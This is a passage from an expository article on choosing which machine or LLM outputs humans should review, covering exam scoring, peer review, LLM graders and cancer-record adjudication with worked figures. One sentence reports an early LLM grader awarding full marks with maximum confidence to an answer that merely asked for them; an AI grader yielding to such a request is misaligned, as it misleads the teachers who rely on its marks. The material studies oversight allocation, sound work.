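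*Targeted Double Scoring of Performance Tasks Using a Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Sinharay, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of range as a problem in Bayesian decision theory, with loss functions that describe how serious each kind of mistake is. A simplified example shows how these losses determine a range. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a rater's mark differs from the candidate's true mark by an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If nothing else is known about the candidate, a first rating of 62 leaves a 34% chance that the true mark is below 60, while a first rating of 75 leaves a chance of about 0.1%.

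Suppose avoiding a wrong decision is worth 20 ratings, and a second rating always leads to the right decision. A second rating is then worth buying whenever the risk of a wrong decision is above 1 in 20, which happens for first ratings between about 52 and 68. If avoiding the licensing of an unqualified person is worth 100 ratings, the upper end rises to about 72 and the lower end stays the same. In practice, a second rating can also be wrong, which makes it less valuable, so both ranges would be narrower.

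Miao and colleagues checked the ranges that ETS was already using. This is difficult because no one knows how a second rater would have scored the responses outside those ranges. They filled in the missing ratings statistically, also used decision theory, and concluded that the existing ranges were effective.

*Optimizing cost-effectiveness in remote objective structured clinical examinations through targeted double scoring* tested the method on a remote clinical exam taken by 550 medical students in China, with three stations and a pass mark of 60 out of 100. Two raters had scored every student, so the researchers could calculate the cost of using fewer second ratings. Some configurations would have cost up to 70% less than full double scoring.

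A human gives the first rating in both exams, but the same rule works when a machine does, and Texas rescores some answers near performance levels in its state tests. A patent on exam scoring, *Methods for improving certainty of test-taker performance determinations*, covers a closely related rule. The method first estimates each test-taker's performance level from the multiple-choice items and one scoring of the written answers, then rescores only the written answers whose adjustment could change that level. It also assigns the more reliable readers to the answers most likely to affect the outcome.

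A rule that selects scores whose correction *could* change the level is cruder than reward sampling. In the earlier example, it would select both X's and Y's answers, because a 5 from the examiner would raise Y's global score, however unlikely a 5 is. But the rule doesn't need an agreement matrix, so a board could apply it to a new exam on the first day.

*JaTeCS an open-source JAva TExt Categorization System* (2017) describes a document-sorting toolkit that offers a choice similar to the one in the 2021 exam study. It can rank a classifier's decisions for human inspection by either confidence or utility. Utility matters in tasks such as finding documents for a lawsuit, where some types of error are more important to correct than others.

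A fixed range is also fairer than a weighted draw. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo describes two students, Casey and Leila, who write answers of similar quality. Casey's is among the 20% that two raters score. They give it 0 and 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's answer gets a single rating of 0, which stands. Palermo objects that Casey benefited by chance from a more careful process, and recommends either resolving disagreements for everyone or rescoring systematically, for instance by targeting the responses most likely to contain errors.

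Reward sampling has the same problem. If a hundred candidates have the same scores as X, the draw will pick some of their answers and leave others, and a check would have raised the global score for about 38% of those it leaves. With a critical range, every candidate with the same scores gets the same treatment. But, as with any threshold, the board can no longer control the exact number of checks.

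### Repairability, impact and cost

So far, a check has been worth more if an error is likely and if it matters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add two further considerations for LLM assistants that produce more answers than people can review. A reviewer may be unable to repair a wrong answer even after spotting it, and some answers take longer to check than others. Their formula is:

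review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Repairability, between 0 and 1, is the product of two judgements: whether the evidence needed for the repair is available, and whether it points to one clear correction. For example, a reviewer can fix a number misquoted from a table by copying the right one. But when an answer claims more than the evidence supports, the reviewer may see the error without knowing what the answer should have said.

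When all checks take the same time, the reviewers check the answers with the highest values. When the times differ, ranking answers by value per minute is only a good approximation. Suppose that reviewers have 10 minutes, one answer is worth 7 points and takes 6 minutes, and two others are worth 5 points each and take 5 minutes each. Reviewers who follow the ranking check the first answer and don't have enough time left for another, so they gain 7 points. Checking the other two would have gained them 10.

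For exam scores, repairability hardly varies, because an examiner can enter a mark for almost any answer. Cost varies with the length of the recording. If all recordings are equally long, that leaves risk times impact, which reward sampling calculates in more detail.

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 short answers about financial tables and scientific claims, which they built from 120 facts in two public datasets. Half of the answers were correct, and the researchers planted errors of five types in the other half. The budget was 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers. Two queues used the same risk estimates, but one ranked the answers by risk alone and the other by review value.

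Both queues missed about 60% of the wrong answers (60.5% for risk, 60.0% for review value). No queue could have missed fewer than 60%, because 144 reviews can reach at most 40% of the 360 errors. The queues differed more in how many errors were repaired. Park and colleagues counted an error as repaired only if a fixed rule could derive the correction from the data. Ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and left 88.1% of the wrong answers exposed to users, while ranking by review value led to about 102 repairs and left 71.6% exposed.

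The next table gives the repairability and impact values that the researchers assigned to each error type, and the share of those errors that the review-value queue left unreviewed in one run.

| Planted error | Repairability | Impact | Product | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
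| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

An answer with a 90% risk of distorted scope would have a review value of 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.16, so it would rank below an answer with only a 40% risk of a wrong number, which would have a review value of 0.40. The queue therefore filled up with numerical errors, which are easy to fix and which the researchers had rated least serious. When they weighted each wrong answer by its impact, the review-value queue left a share of 0.668 unreviewed, compared with 0.549 for the risk queue.

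A smaller test on 200 answers shows how much the best ranking depends on the measure of success. An LLM estimated the risks, and the budget was again 20%.

| Ranking | Wrong answers still exposed after repair | Impact-weighted share left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 75% | 69% |
| Risk × repairability | 64% | 77% |
| Risk × repairability × impact | 72% | 64% |

The values for repairability and impact are assumptions, not measurements of what human reviewers can fix, and the main result is sensitive to them. When Park and colleagues raised both components of repairability by 0.2 for every error type, the review-value queue left 88.8% of the wrong answers exposed, slightly more than the risk queue. With random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction, review value still won in 84% of trials. The planted errors also favour the method, because an error's type determines its assumed repairability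 and largely determines whether the fixed rules can repair it. The benchmark shows that two queues can catch the same number of errors but differ greatly in usefulness. The size of that difference with natural errors and real reviewers is unknown.

### Buying human judgments on parts of a decision

A board can also send only part of an item for human review. An examiner could judge only the pronunciation in a recording, for instance, and leave grammar to the machine. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this choice in the peer review of scientific papers. They split a review into ten aspects, such as novelty, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An LLM scores all ten, a human judges only a few, and a statistical model predicts the paper's average reviewer score from both.

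For a linear prediction model that uses the same aspects for every paper, they derived a simple expression for the value of asking a human about aspect *j*:

value of aspect *j* = *β*ⱼ² × Var(*H*ⱼ⊥)

*H*ⱼ⊥ is the part of the human judgment that the LLM's scores can't predict, and its variance measures how much is left to learn. *β*ⱼ is the weight of that part in predicting the paper's overall score. An aspect is worth a human judgment only if both factors are large. If the LLM always rates clarity 0.3 points higher than humans do, the disagreement is large, but the model can subtract 0.3, so a human judgment would add nothing. If the LLM gives nearly every paper the same mark for novelty while humans vary widely, a human judgment can add much more.

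Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. With scores from GPT-5-mini alone, the prediction missed the average reviewer score by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. With human judgments on all ten aspects, the average error was 0.481. Adding three human judgments to GPT-5-mini's scores brought the error to 0.475. When other models did the scoring, the error with three human judgments was within 0.004 points of the error with all ten for GPT-4.1, and within 0.013 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

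Plausible shortcuts did much worse than the full rule. One ranked the aspects by importance alone (*β*ⱼ), without accounting for what the LLM could already predict. It was significantly worse than choosing aspects at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Another picked the aspects on which the LLM and the human would probably disagree most. With two aspects per paper, its error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the full rule's.

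The rule nearly always selected the same aspects. With a budget of three, it picked novelty, significance and support for the claims for every paper, and a fixed list of those three performed identically. More elaborate rules that adapted to each paper did slightly worse. An organisation could therefore test whether a short fixed list is enough before building a system that calculates a separate value for every item.

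The experiment made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because an LLM extracted the human judgments from existing reviews and the scores in those same reviews formed the target. Tan and colleagues repeated the test with one reviewer's judgments and the average score of the others as the target. Three aspects then recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten would bring, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test. Tan and colleagues don't claim that the method saves hours, since a reviewer has to read the paper however many aspects the form covers. An examiner judging pronunciation would likewise have to listen to the whole recording.

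### Errors in the agreement matrix

Reward sampling depends on every entry in a row of the agreement matrix, and some entries are estimated from very few cases. In the Low B1 row, the board would get the entries 0.0057 and 0.0029 if humans had given two of about 350 past answers a 1 and one a 5. If so, Y's entire expected reward comes from a single answer. With only 50 past answers, the board would most likely have seen no such case, and the entry would be zero.

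For X this hardly matters, because the 0.27 for High B1 makes up most of the expected reward. But that figure too can become outdated when the board changes its prompts, its candidates or its scoring engine. Suppose an update corrects the machine's tendency to score too low, so that only 5% of the answers it scores Low B1 should be at High B1 and none higher. X's true expected reward would fall from 0.38 to 0.05. A board still using the old matrix would keep sending such answers to examiners, leaving fewer checks for others.

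Shah and colleagues measured how errors in the probabilities affect their own score. In a simulation with two possible states, they shifted the model's probabilities by one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. Roughly half of the worthless checks then appeared to have value. The effect depended on where the boundaries lay and which probabilities were wrong, and some of the shifts didn't make any worthless checks appear valuable.

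As with uncertainty sampling, probabilities for each individual answer would be better than a matrix row, but reward sampling needs a probability for every score level. A single confidence figure is not enough because it doesn't show whether the right score is higher or lower, or by how much.

### Disagreement about what counts as valuable

Reward-based selection requires someone to decide how much each change in the result matters. Singla and colleagues count every one-level change equally, but a university that admits students at C1 or above cares about that boundary far more than the rest, and a visa office may care about a different one. The absolute difference also treats scores that are too low and too high equally, whereas a licensing body may worry mainly about passing people who should fail.

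Such weights can decide the outcome even if no one has stated them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other is shorter and picks one option. If the two criteria that the longer answer meets have a weight of 0.35 each and the two that the shorter answer meets have a weight of 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, the shorter answer wins by the same margin. The rubric lists all four criteria but is compatible with both sets of weights.

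LLM judges often pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result on each criterion and told them to leave a comparison undecided if each answer was better on at least one criterion. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Models that reasoned before answering made almost no such mistakes in a similar test, but reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. An LLM asked to rank scores by how important they are to check could likewise apply its own weights.

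Their remedy is to compare the two answers under every weighting the rubric allows. If one answer always wins, the verdict stands. Otherwise, someone must declare an additional assumption or send the case to a human. An exam board could apply the same test to its review list by calculating expected rewards under several defensible value functions. X's answer might rank high if all levels count equally but at the bottom if only C1 matters. Answers that rank high under every version are safe choices for review, and the rest of the list depends on a policy decision that the board should make openly.

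### Scores that reviewers never reach

A low expected reward can become permanent. Suppose that 1,000 of the exam's 6,000 answers have an expected reward of 0.2 and the other 5,000 have an expected reward of zero. If the board added 0.001 to each expected reward and drew 600 answers, it would review only about 20 of those 5,000. If a new fault in the machine affected 50 of the 5,000, the chance that examiners heard none of the affected answers would be roughly 80%. A strict ranking with the same budget would select none of the 5,000.

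This would be harmless if the expected rewards were right, since errors in those answers would not change any global score. But the expected rewards come from the matrix, and the board would collect almost no evidence from these answers that the matrix is wrong. Candidates may also see their scores on individual answers. Singla and colleagues note that these scores indicate particular skills, so an error that doesn't change the global score can still mislead a student about what to practise.

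In the peer-review experiment, the rule never chose ethics and societal impact, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. When human judgments vary so little, the formula gives the aspect almost no value, however serious a rare ethical problem might be. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which aspects a human must always judge, and also have people fully review a random fraction of papers. In their tests, always having a human judge ethics added one judgment per paper and changed the prediction error by no more than 0.0071 points.

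## The exam-scoring experiment and the accuracy gained at each budget

Singla and colleagues ran random, uncertainty and reward sampling on the same exam answers with the same budgets. No other published study appears to have compared all three methods on exam scores. With all four trained scoring models, reward sampling gave the most accurate global scores at every budget, while uncertainty sampling was barely better than random sampling.

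### The exam and the scorers

The answers came from the Simulated Oral Proficiency Interview (SOPI), a speaking test in use since 1992. Second Language Testing, Inc. collected them while giving the exam to English learners. The data cover eight versions of the exam, called forms, each with six prompts and about 7,200 speakers, most of them from the Philippines. *Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens* (Bamdev, Grover and colleagues, 2021) describes one prompt, in which candidates give their opinion on a government's decision to use forest land for a new library. They have 30 seconds to prepare and one to two minutes to speak.

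Three of the prompts are at level B1, one is at B2 and two are at C1. An answer can't score above the level of its prompt, so even an excellent answer to a B1 prompt gets only High B1. Two experts score each answer independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The experiment treated the resulting score as correct.

Two of the trained scorers used BERT and two used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word. Singla, Gupta and colleagues had built all four for the same exam in *Speaker-Conditioned Hierarchical Modeling for Automated Speech Scoring* (2021). The baseline version of each scorer grades one answer at a time from an automatic transcript, and the two-stage version also uses information from the candidate's other five answers. In that earlier work, baseline BERT matched the human score on an average of 3.74 answers out of six, or 62%, and two-stage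 BERT on 4.01, or 67%.

The fifth scorer was artificial. To make this "pseudo model", the researchers took the human scores and randomly changed 25% of them.

The researchers simulated the human review. For each scorer, they calculated an agreement matrix from one group of candidates and tested the rules on another. They used each rule to select between 10% and 80% of the second group's answers, replaced the machine's scores for those answers with the recorded human scores, and recalculated every candidate's global score. Accuracy is the share of candidates whose recalculated global score equals the one based entirely on human scores.

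### Accuracy at each budget

Without review, baseline BERT gave 66% of candidates the right global score, with a QWK of 0.56. Review improved both figures as follows:

| Measure and rule | 10% reviewed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy, uncertainty | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy, reward | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
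| QWK, random | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| QWK, uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| QWK, reward | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Reward sampling added 8 points of accuracy for each of the first two tenths of the answers reviewed. Each further tenth added about 3 points up to a budget of 40%, 1.5 points up to 60% and 2 points up to 80%. Random sampling added 3 points per tenth up to 60% and 4.5 points per tenth after that. Reward sampling therefore led random sampling by 5 points at a budget of 10%, 10 points at both 20% and 40%, 7 points at 60% and 2 points at 80%.

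Suppose the exam board from the earlier examples, with 1,000 candidates and 6,000 answers, got the same results. With 1,200 checks, reward sampling would correct the global scores of 160 candidates, at a cost of 7.5 checks each. Random sampling would correct 60, at a cost of 20 checks each. If the board then raised its budget from 40% to 60%, reward sampling would use another 1,200 checks to correct only 30 more candidates, or 40 checks each. (These are net figures, since a correction can also make a global score wrong.)

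The rules also differ in the budget they need for the same result. Reward sampling reached 82% accuracy with 20% of the answers reviewed. Based on straight lines between the published points, random sampling would need about 53% and uncertainty sampling about 47%. For the board, random sampling would mean about 3,200 checks instead of 1,200. For a QWK of 0.80, the budgets are about 30% for reward sampling, 60% for uncertainty sampling and 63% for random sampling.

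The choice of rule matters less at large budgets, and hardly at all for a board that can check four answers in five, partly because the rules increasingly choose the same answers. Krishna (2021), one of the researchers, explains in the blog post *Bringing humans into the loop in Automated Scoring* that a selection method need not be very good when the sample is so large. At 100%, all three rules would send every answer for review and reach perfect accuracy by definition.

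### Results for the other scorers

The next table gives accuracy and QWK for all five scorers at a budget of 20%. In each cell, accuracy comes first.

| Scorer | No review | Random | Uncertainty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, baseline | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| BERT, two-stage | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| LSTM, baseline | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.71 |
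| LSTM, two-stage | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.75 |
| Pseudo model | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.78 |

For the trained scorers, reward sampling beat random sampling by 7 to 11 points of accuracy. To match it, random sampling would need a budget of 40% for the baseline LSTM and between 53% and 57% for the others.

Across the four trained scorers and five budgets, uncertainty sampling was on average only about 1 point more accurate than random sampling, though it had the higher accuracy in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On QWK, it never beat random sampling at a budget of 10% or 20%, and at 20% it was worse for all four scorers. This may be because its weights don't account for the size of an error, while QWK penalises large errors more.

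The paper's summary gives average accuracy gains at a 30% budget of 19.8% for reward sampling, 12.2% for uncertainty sampling and 8.6% for random sampling. It also gives an average QWK gain of 25.6% for reward sampling. These figures match the published tables only if they are gains in percentage points (hundredths for QWK) and include the pseudo model. Without the pseudo model, linear interpolation between the published points gives accuracy gains of about 19, 11 and 9 points, and uncertainty sampling's lead over random sampling shrinks from 3.6 points to about 1.5.

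### Why uncertainty sampling won on the pseudo model

On the pseudo model, uncertainty sampling had the highest accuracy at every budget up to 60% and tied with reward sampling at 80%. Its lead over reward sampling was 4 points at 20% and 1 point at 10%, 40% and 60%. Singla and colleagues suggest that correcting single answers improves the global scores more reliably when the errors are random, as they are in the pseudo model.

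The results for random sampling allow a rough test of this explanation. Reviewing 20% of the answers at random corrects a fifth of the errors. For the pseudo model, which gets 25% of the answers wrong, that is a gain of 5 points in item-level accuracy, and global accuracy rose by 4. Baseline BERT gets about 38% of the answers wrong, so the same review adds about 7.5 points in item-level accuracy, and global accuracy rose by 6. In both cases, each point of item-level accuracy brought about 0.8 points of global accuracy. A typical correction was therefore worth no more on the pseudo model than on BERT. (BERT's item-level error rate comes from the earlier paper, so the comparison is approximate.)

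A more likely explanation is that random changes create errors that are easy to spot from the score alone. In the form that Bamdev and colleagues analysed, 57% of the 47,309 answers were at High B1, while fewer than 3% were at A2 and fewer than 1% at High B2. Changing scores at random moves many answers from the common levels to the rare ones, where the wrong scores outnumber the right ones. Suppose that a quarter of the scores in this form change, each to one of the other four levels with equal probability:

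| Level after the change | Answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 3,786 | 76% |
| Low B1 | 8,006 | 31% |
| High B1 | 21,572 | 6% |
| Low B2 | 10,739 | 21% |
| High B2 | 3,206 | 92% |

A2 and High B2 together would have 15% of the answers but 49% of the errors. Uncertainty sampling gives these two levels by far the highest weights, so reviewing 20% of the answers this way would catch about 44% of all errors, compared with 20% for random sampling.

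Many of these errors would also be large, because most of the answers wrongly placed at A2 belong at High B1 or Low B2, two or three levels higher. Correcting them is more likely to change a global score. Before review, the pseudo model had higher accuracy than two-stage BERT (0.72 against 0.69) but lower QWK (0.57 against 0.60), which is consistent with its errors being larger.

The agreement matrix, which Singla and colleagues calculated from their training set, may also have contributed to this result. This is harmless for the pseudo model, since the same random process produced its errors in both the training and test sets. But a trained scorer usually makes fewer mistakes on answers it has learned from. The paper does not make clear whether the scorers had learned from the same candidates used to calculate the matrix. If they had, the matrix would have understated their errors and could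 have ranked the levels wrongly. However, reward sampling used the same matrix and still did well.

No real scoring engine makes errors like these, so the pseudo model is a poor basis for predicting how well uncertainty sampling would work in an actual exam. But it shows that uncertainty sampling can beat reward sampling, even on global accuracy, when its signal separates right scores from wrong ones well enough. Uncertainty sampling may therefore have done poorly with the trained scorers more because the agreement matrix is a weak signal than because the method itself is weak.

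### How far the results apply

All the evidence comes from one exam, taken mostly by people from one country, and from scorers that were weak by current standards. The scorers got between 31% and 36% of the global scores wrong before review, so there were many errors to correct. If an exam board's machine got only 10% of global scores wrong, no selection rule could raise accuracy by more than 10 points, so the 10-point lead over random sampling would be impossible.

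The number of checks also understates the human work, because each replacement score came from two expert ratings and sometimes a third. A single examiner's score is less reliable. *Multi-modal Automated Speech Scoring using Attention Fusion* (Grover, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports QWKs between 0.56 and 0.82 for agreement between two human raters on each SOPI prompt. To match the quality of correction that the experiment assumed, a board with time for 1,200 ratings could review at most 600 answers, or 10% instead of 20%. For baseline BERT, accuracy would then be 74% instead of 82%.

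Singla and colleagues report one result for each combination of scorer, rule and budget, without repeated draws or error bars. If they tested on a fifth of the candidates from one form, as in the earlier paper, the test set had about 1,440 candidates. An accuracy of 72% would then have a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.3 points. Differences of 1 point between uncertainty and random sampling could easily be chance. Reward sampling's lead is much larger and appears with all four trained scorers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

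The measure of success also favours reward sampling, which picks answers for their effect on the global score and is then judged by that score. This is reasonable for an exam whose global score decides who gets a job. But a school that gives students feedback on each answer would need the item-level accuracy after review, which the paper doesn't report. Without it, readers can't tell whether uncertainty sampling found many more errors than random sampling without changing many global scores, or found hardly any more.

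According to Bamdev and colleagues, the company uses SOPI to screen job applicants, and an analysis of the work had set B2 as the minimum level. For this purpose, the important errors in the global score are those that put a candidate on the wrong side of B2. Reward sampling in the experiment gave a change from A2 to Low B1, which would leave the applicant below the minimum either way, the same value as a change that crossed B2. The experiment did not include a version that counted only changes across the B2 boundary, which might have served the employers better with the same budget.

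### A stronger form of uncertainty sampling

Newer graders can estimate confidence for each answer instead of each score level, which can make uncertainty sampling much more effective. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, tested such a grader on a university data mining exam. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight LLM, on marked answers from earlier years and then on part of the new exam. The grader sends an answer to the teacher if its confidence for that answer is below a threshold.

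Without review, the grader gave exactly the right mark on 74.4% of 180 test answers. The paper reports how many answers went to the teacher at three thresholds and how many of the other marks were right. If the teacher corrects every error, the final accuracy can be calculated and compared with that of a random review of the same size:

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Accuracy after review | Accuracy after random review |
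|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 81% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 85% | 79% |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 91% | 82% |

At the middle threshold, 19 of the 29 checks (66%) would find an error, compared with 26% of random checks. Selecting answers by the grader's confidence worked even better for large errors, of two marks or more. The 29 answers included 9 of the 12 large errors in the test, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 2.

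These gains of 4 to 9 points over random review are much larger than the gain of about 1 point from uncertainty sampling in the SOPI experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because this experiment measured the accuracy of single marks and the SOPI experiment measured the accuracy of global scores. Still, repeating the SOPI experiment with a signal this good would be a much harder test for reward sampling.

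Producing the signal took a lot of human work, however. The exam had 976 answers, and the researchers used the teachers' marks on 657 of them to train the grader and on another 139 to calibrate it. The 29 answers sent for review are 16% of the remaining 180. In total, teachers would have marked 825 answers, or 85% of the exam. The method would save a large share of the work only if it needed far fewer marked answers or the exam were much bigger. The confidence was also easy to manipulate before the grader had enough training on the course. At that stage, the grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was simply a request for them.

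### Follow-ups with LLM graders

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with an LLM grader, on SOPI or any other exam. Research on LLM grading has focused on finding doubtful grades. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs grade 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises. Their method, a form of uncertainty sampling, runs the same prompt several times and sends uncertain grades to a person.

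Other projects still use hand-made rules to choose which answers a person reviews. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of calculus quizzes, flagged a few kinds of suspicious result, such as a correct final answer with less than full credit or marks that varied widely between runs. The study had no systematic method for deciding when to ask for human review.

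The closest thing to a replication is a test by Park and colleagues on LLM answers about financial tables and scientific claims. It compared random review with rankings by risk and by review value. The next table gives the share of wrong answers that still reach users after review and repair. The random-review figures for budgets other than 20% follow from the paper's formula.

| Ranking | 5% reviewed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
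|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 82.3% |
| Risk | 98.9% | 96.2% | 88.1% | 70.4% |
| Review value | 90.3% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 55.6% |

As in the SOPI experiment, the rule that considered the effect of a correction was clearly the best, and the rule that considered only the chance of an error did little better than random choice at small budgets. At 5% and 10% it did slightly worse than random, because it sent reviewers to errors they could not repair. But the researchers had planted the errors, and the answers did not combine into anything like a global score. The test supports the general idea of reward-based selection but does not show how much accuracy it would add to an exam.

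Tan and colleagues' setup is closer to an exam, because the LLM's scores for ten aspects of a paper feed into one overall score. But their rule selects which aspects of a paper a person should judge, whereas an exam board has to choose among thousands of answers from different candidates.

A direct test with an LLM grader would need little new technology. The CHiLLER grader already calculates a probability for every possible mark on each answer. Reward sampling could use these probabilities in place of a row of the agreement matrix, so two answers with the same machine score could have different expected rewards. Uncertainty sampling could use the same probabilities, so both rules would have an equally good signal. Researchers could run the comparison on an exam that people have already marked in full, without collecting new ratings from examiners.

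## Why the gains level off

In the SOPI experiment, reward sampling raised accuracy quickly at first and much more slowly as the budget grew. Any rule that raises accuracy quickly at first has to slow down later, because the machine made a fixed number of errors and examiners can correct each one only once.

### The shape of the curve

Let *e* be the share of AI scores that are wrong, *b* the reviewed share, and *R*(*b*) the error recall at that budget. The errors that no reviewer sees make up *e* × (1 − *R*(*b*)) of all scores. With a perfect reviewer, these are the only errors left:

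accuracy after review = 1 − *e* × (1 − *R*(*b*))

Random sampling finds errors in proportion to the budget, so *R*(*b*) = *b* and accuracy rises in a straight line. A perfect selector would send reviewers only wrong scores. Its recall would be *b*/*e* until *b* reached *e*, when no errors would remain. Nobody can build this selector because it would need the right scores in advance, but it gives the upper limit on what any rule could gain.

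The exam board's machine gets 25% of its 6,000 scores wrong. Suppose, as before, that it uses three levels with 2,000 answers each, and that 40%, 25% and 10% of the scores at these levels are wrong. If examiners start with the least reliable level and work down, accuracy develops as follows:

| Reviewed share | Random | Three-level ranking | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
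| 10% | 77.5% | 79% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 95% |
| 40% | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| 60% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 80% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first 2,000 checks find 800 errors, the next 2,000 find 500 and the last 2,000 find 200. The average number of checks per correction rises from 2.5 to 4 and then to 10.

The slope of a curve at any budget is the chance that the next score on the list is wrong. Checking all 6,000 scores finds 1,500 errors in any order, an average of one error per four checks. A rule that does better than this average at the start must do worse later. Random sampling stays at the average throughout, so it eventually catches up. In the table, the ranking's lead grows to 5 points, stays there while examiners work through the middle level, and disappears over the last 2,000 checks.

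*How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, rates confidence signals on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the perfect selector scores 1. A signal that does worse than random choice gets a negative score. The study compares the areas under whole curves, but the same scale works at a single budget. At a 20% budget, the three-level ranking gains 3 of the 15 points that separate random choice from the perfect selector, so it scores 0.2.

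### Measured curves for cancer treatment records

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured such curves, including one for a perfect selector, in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. They gave GPT-5-mini the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model classified each change of drugs as the start of a new "line" of therapy or a continuation of the old one. Clinicians had already classified the same changes. A patient's result counted as wrong if even one of the model's classifications differed from the clinicians'.

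The researchers' own selection rule sorts drug changes by type, such as a drug added, removed or repeated, and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decisions of each type. This record resembles the agreement matrix but grows during the review. The simulation used 100 random groups of 100 patients, with seven patients reviewed at a time. The next table gives the share of patients that clinicians had to review to bring the remaining errors below about 5% of the whole group. The other columns follow from the published accuracies among unreviewed patients.

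| Selection rule | Review needed to reach 5% | Still wrong after 14% reviewed | After 28% | After 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | 26.8% | 21.5% | 16.8% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 23.0% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Record of clinicians' decisions | 44.6% | 20.2% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Perfect selector | 29.8% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 0% |

As the share of scores reviewed rose from 14% to 28%, the rule based on clinicians' decisions removed 9.7 points of error, compared with about 7 for stated confidence and 5.3 for random choice. Over the next 14%, it removed only 5.2 points, less than stated confidence (6.4) and hardly more than random choice (4.7). It was still well ahead overall, but it had already removed the errors that were easy to find.

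The curve for random selection is close to the straight line that the formula predicts. After clinicians had reviewed 42% of the patients, the model's decisions were wrong for about 29% of the rest. At that rate, the share of all patients with a wrong decision would fall to 5% once clinicians had reviewed 83%, and the measured figure was 82%. The fit isn't exact, partly because the model received the clinicians' earlier decisions as examples, which changed some of its other decisions.

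The rule needed less review than stated confidence did in all 100 groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems because any two groups of 100 patients drawn from the same 136 share at least 64 patients.

Errors that reviewers cannot repair limit the gains from a larger budget. In the test by Park and colleagues on financial tables and scientific claims, only about 160 of the 360 wrong answers had a correction that a fixed rule could derive. With the review-value queue, a 40% budget was enough to repair all of these. The other 55.6% of the wrong answers would have stayed uncorrected at any budget. A perfect selector would have repaired the same errors after reviewing 22% of the answers.

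### Two ways to count the remaining errors

The 5% target in the cancer study is a share of all patients, including those clinicians had reviewed. Residual error, *e* × (1 − *R*(*b*)) / (1 − *b*), is a share of the unreviewed scores only. In the earlier example, where the exam board catches half of its errors with 1,200 checks, the remaining errors are 12.5% of all scores but 15.6% of the unreviewed ones. The 15.6% figure is more relevant to a candidate whose answers were not reviewed.

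Gulati and Wunder point out that recall and residual error are not separate pieces of evidence, because at a given budget and error rate, either one determines the other. The same gain in recall lowers residual error more when the machine makes more mistakes. At 5% review, an extra 10 points of recall lowers residual error by 0.6 points if the machine is wrong 6% of the time, and by 1.9 points if it is wrong 18% of the time.

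Residual error can be misleading at large budgets. If the board checks 5,900 of its 6,000 scores, leaving the 100 most confident, and ten of those are wrong, residual error is 10%, although only ten of the 6,000 scores are still wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that averaging residual error over all budgets gives too much weight to such confident errors. They recommend averaging the share of all items that are both wrong and unreviewed. Switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence methods on five of six datasets.

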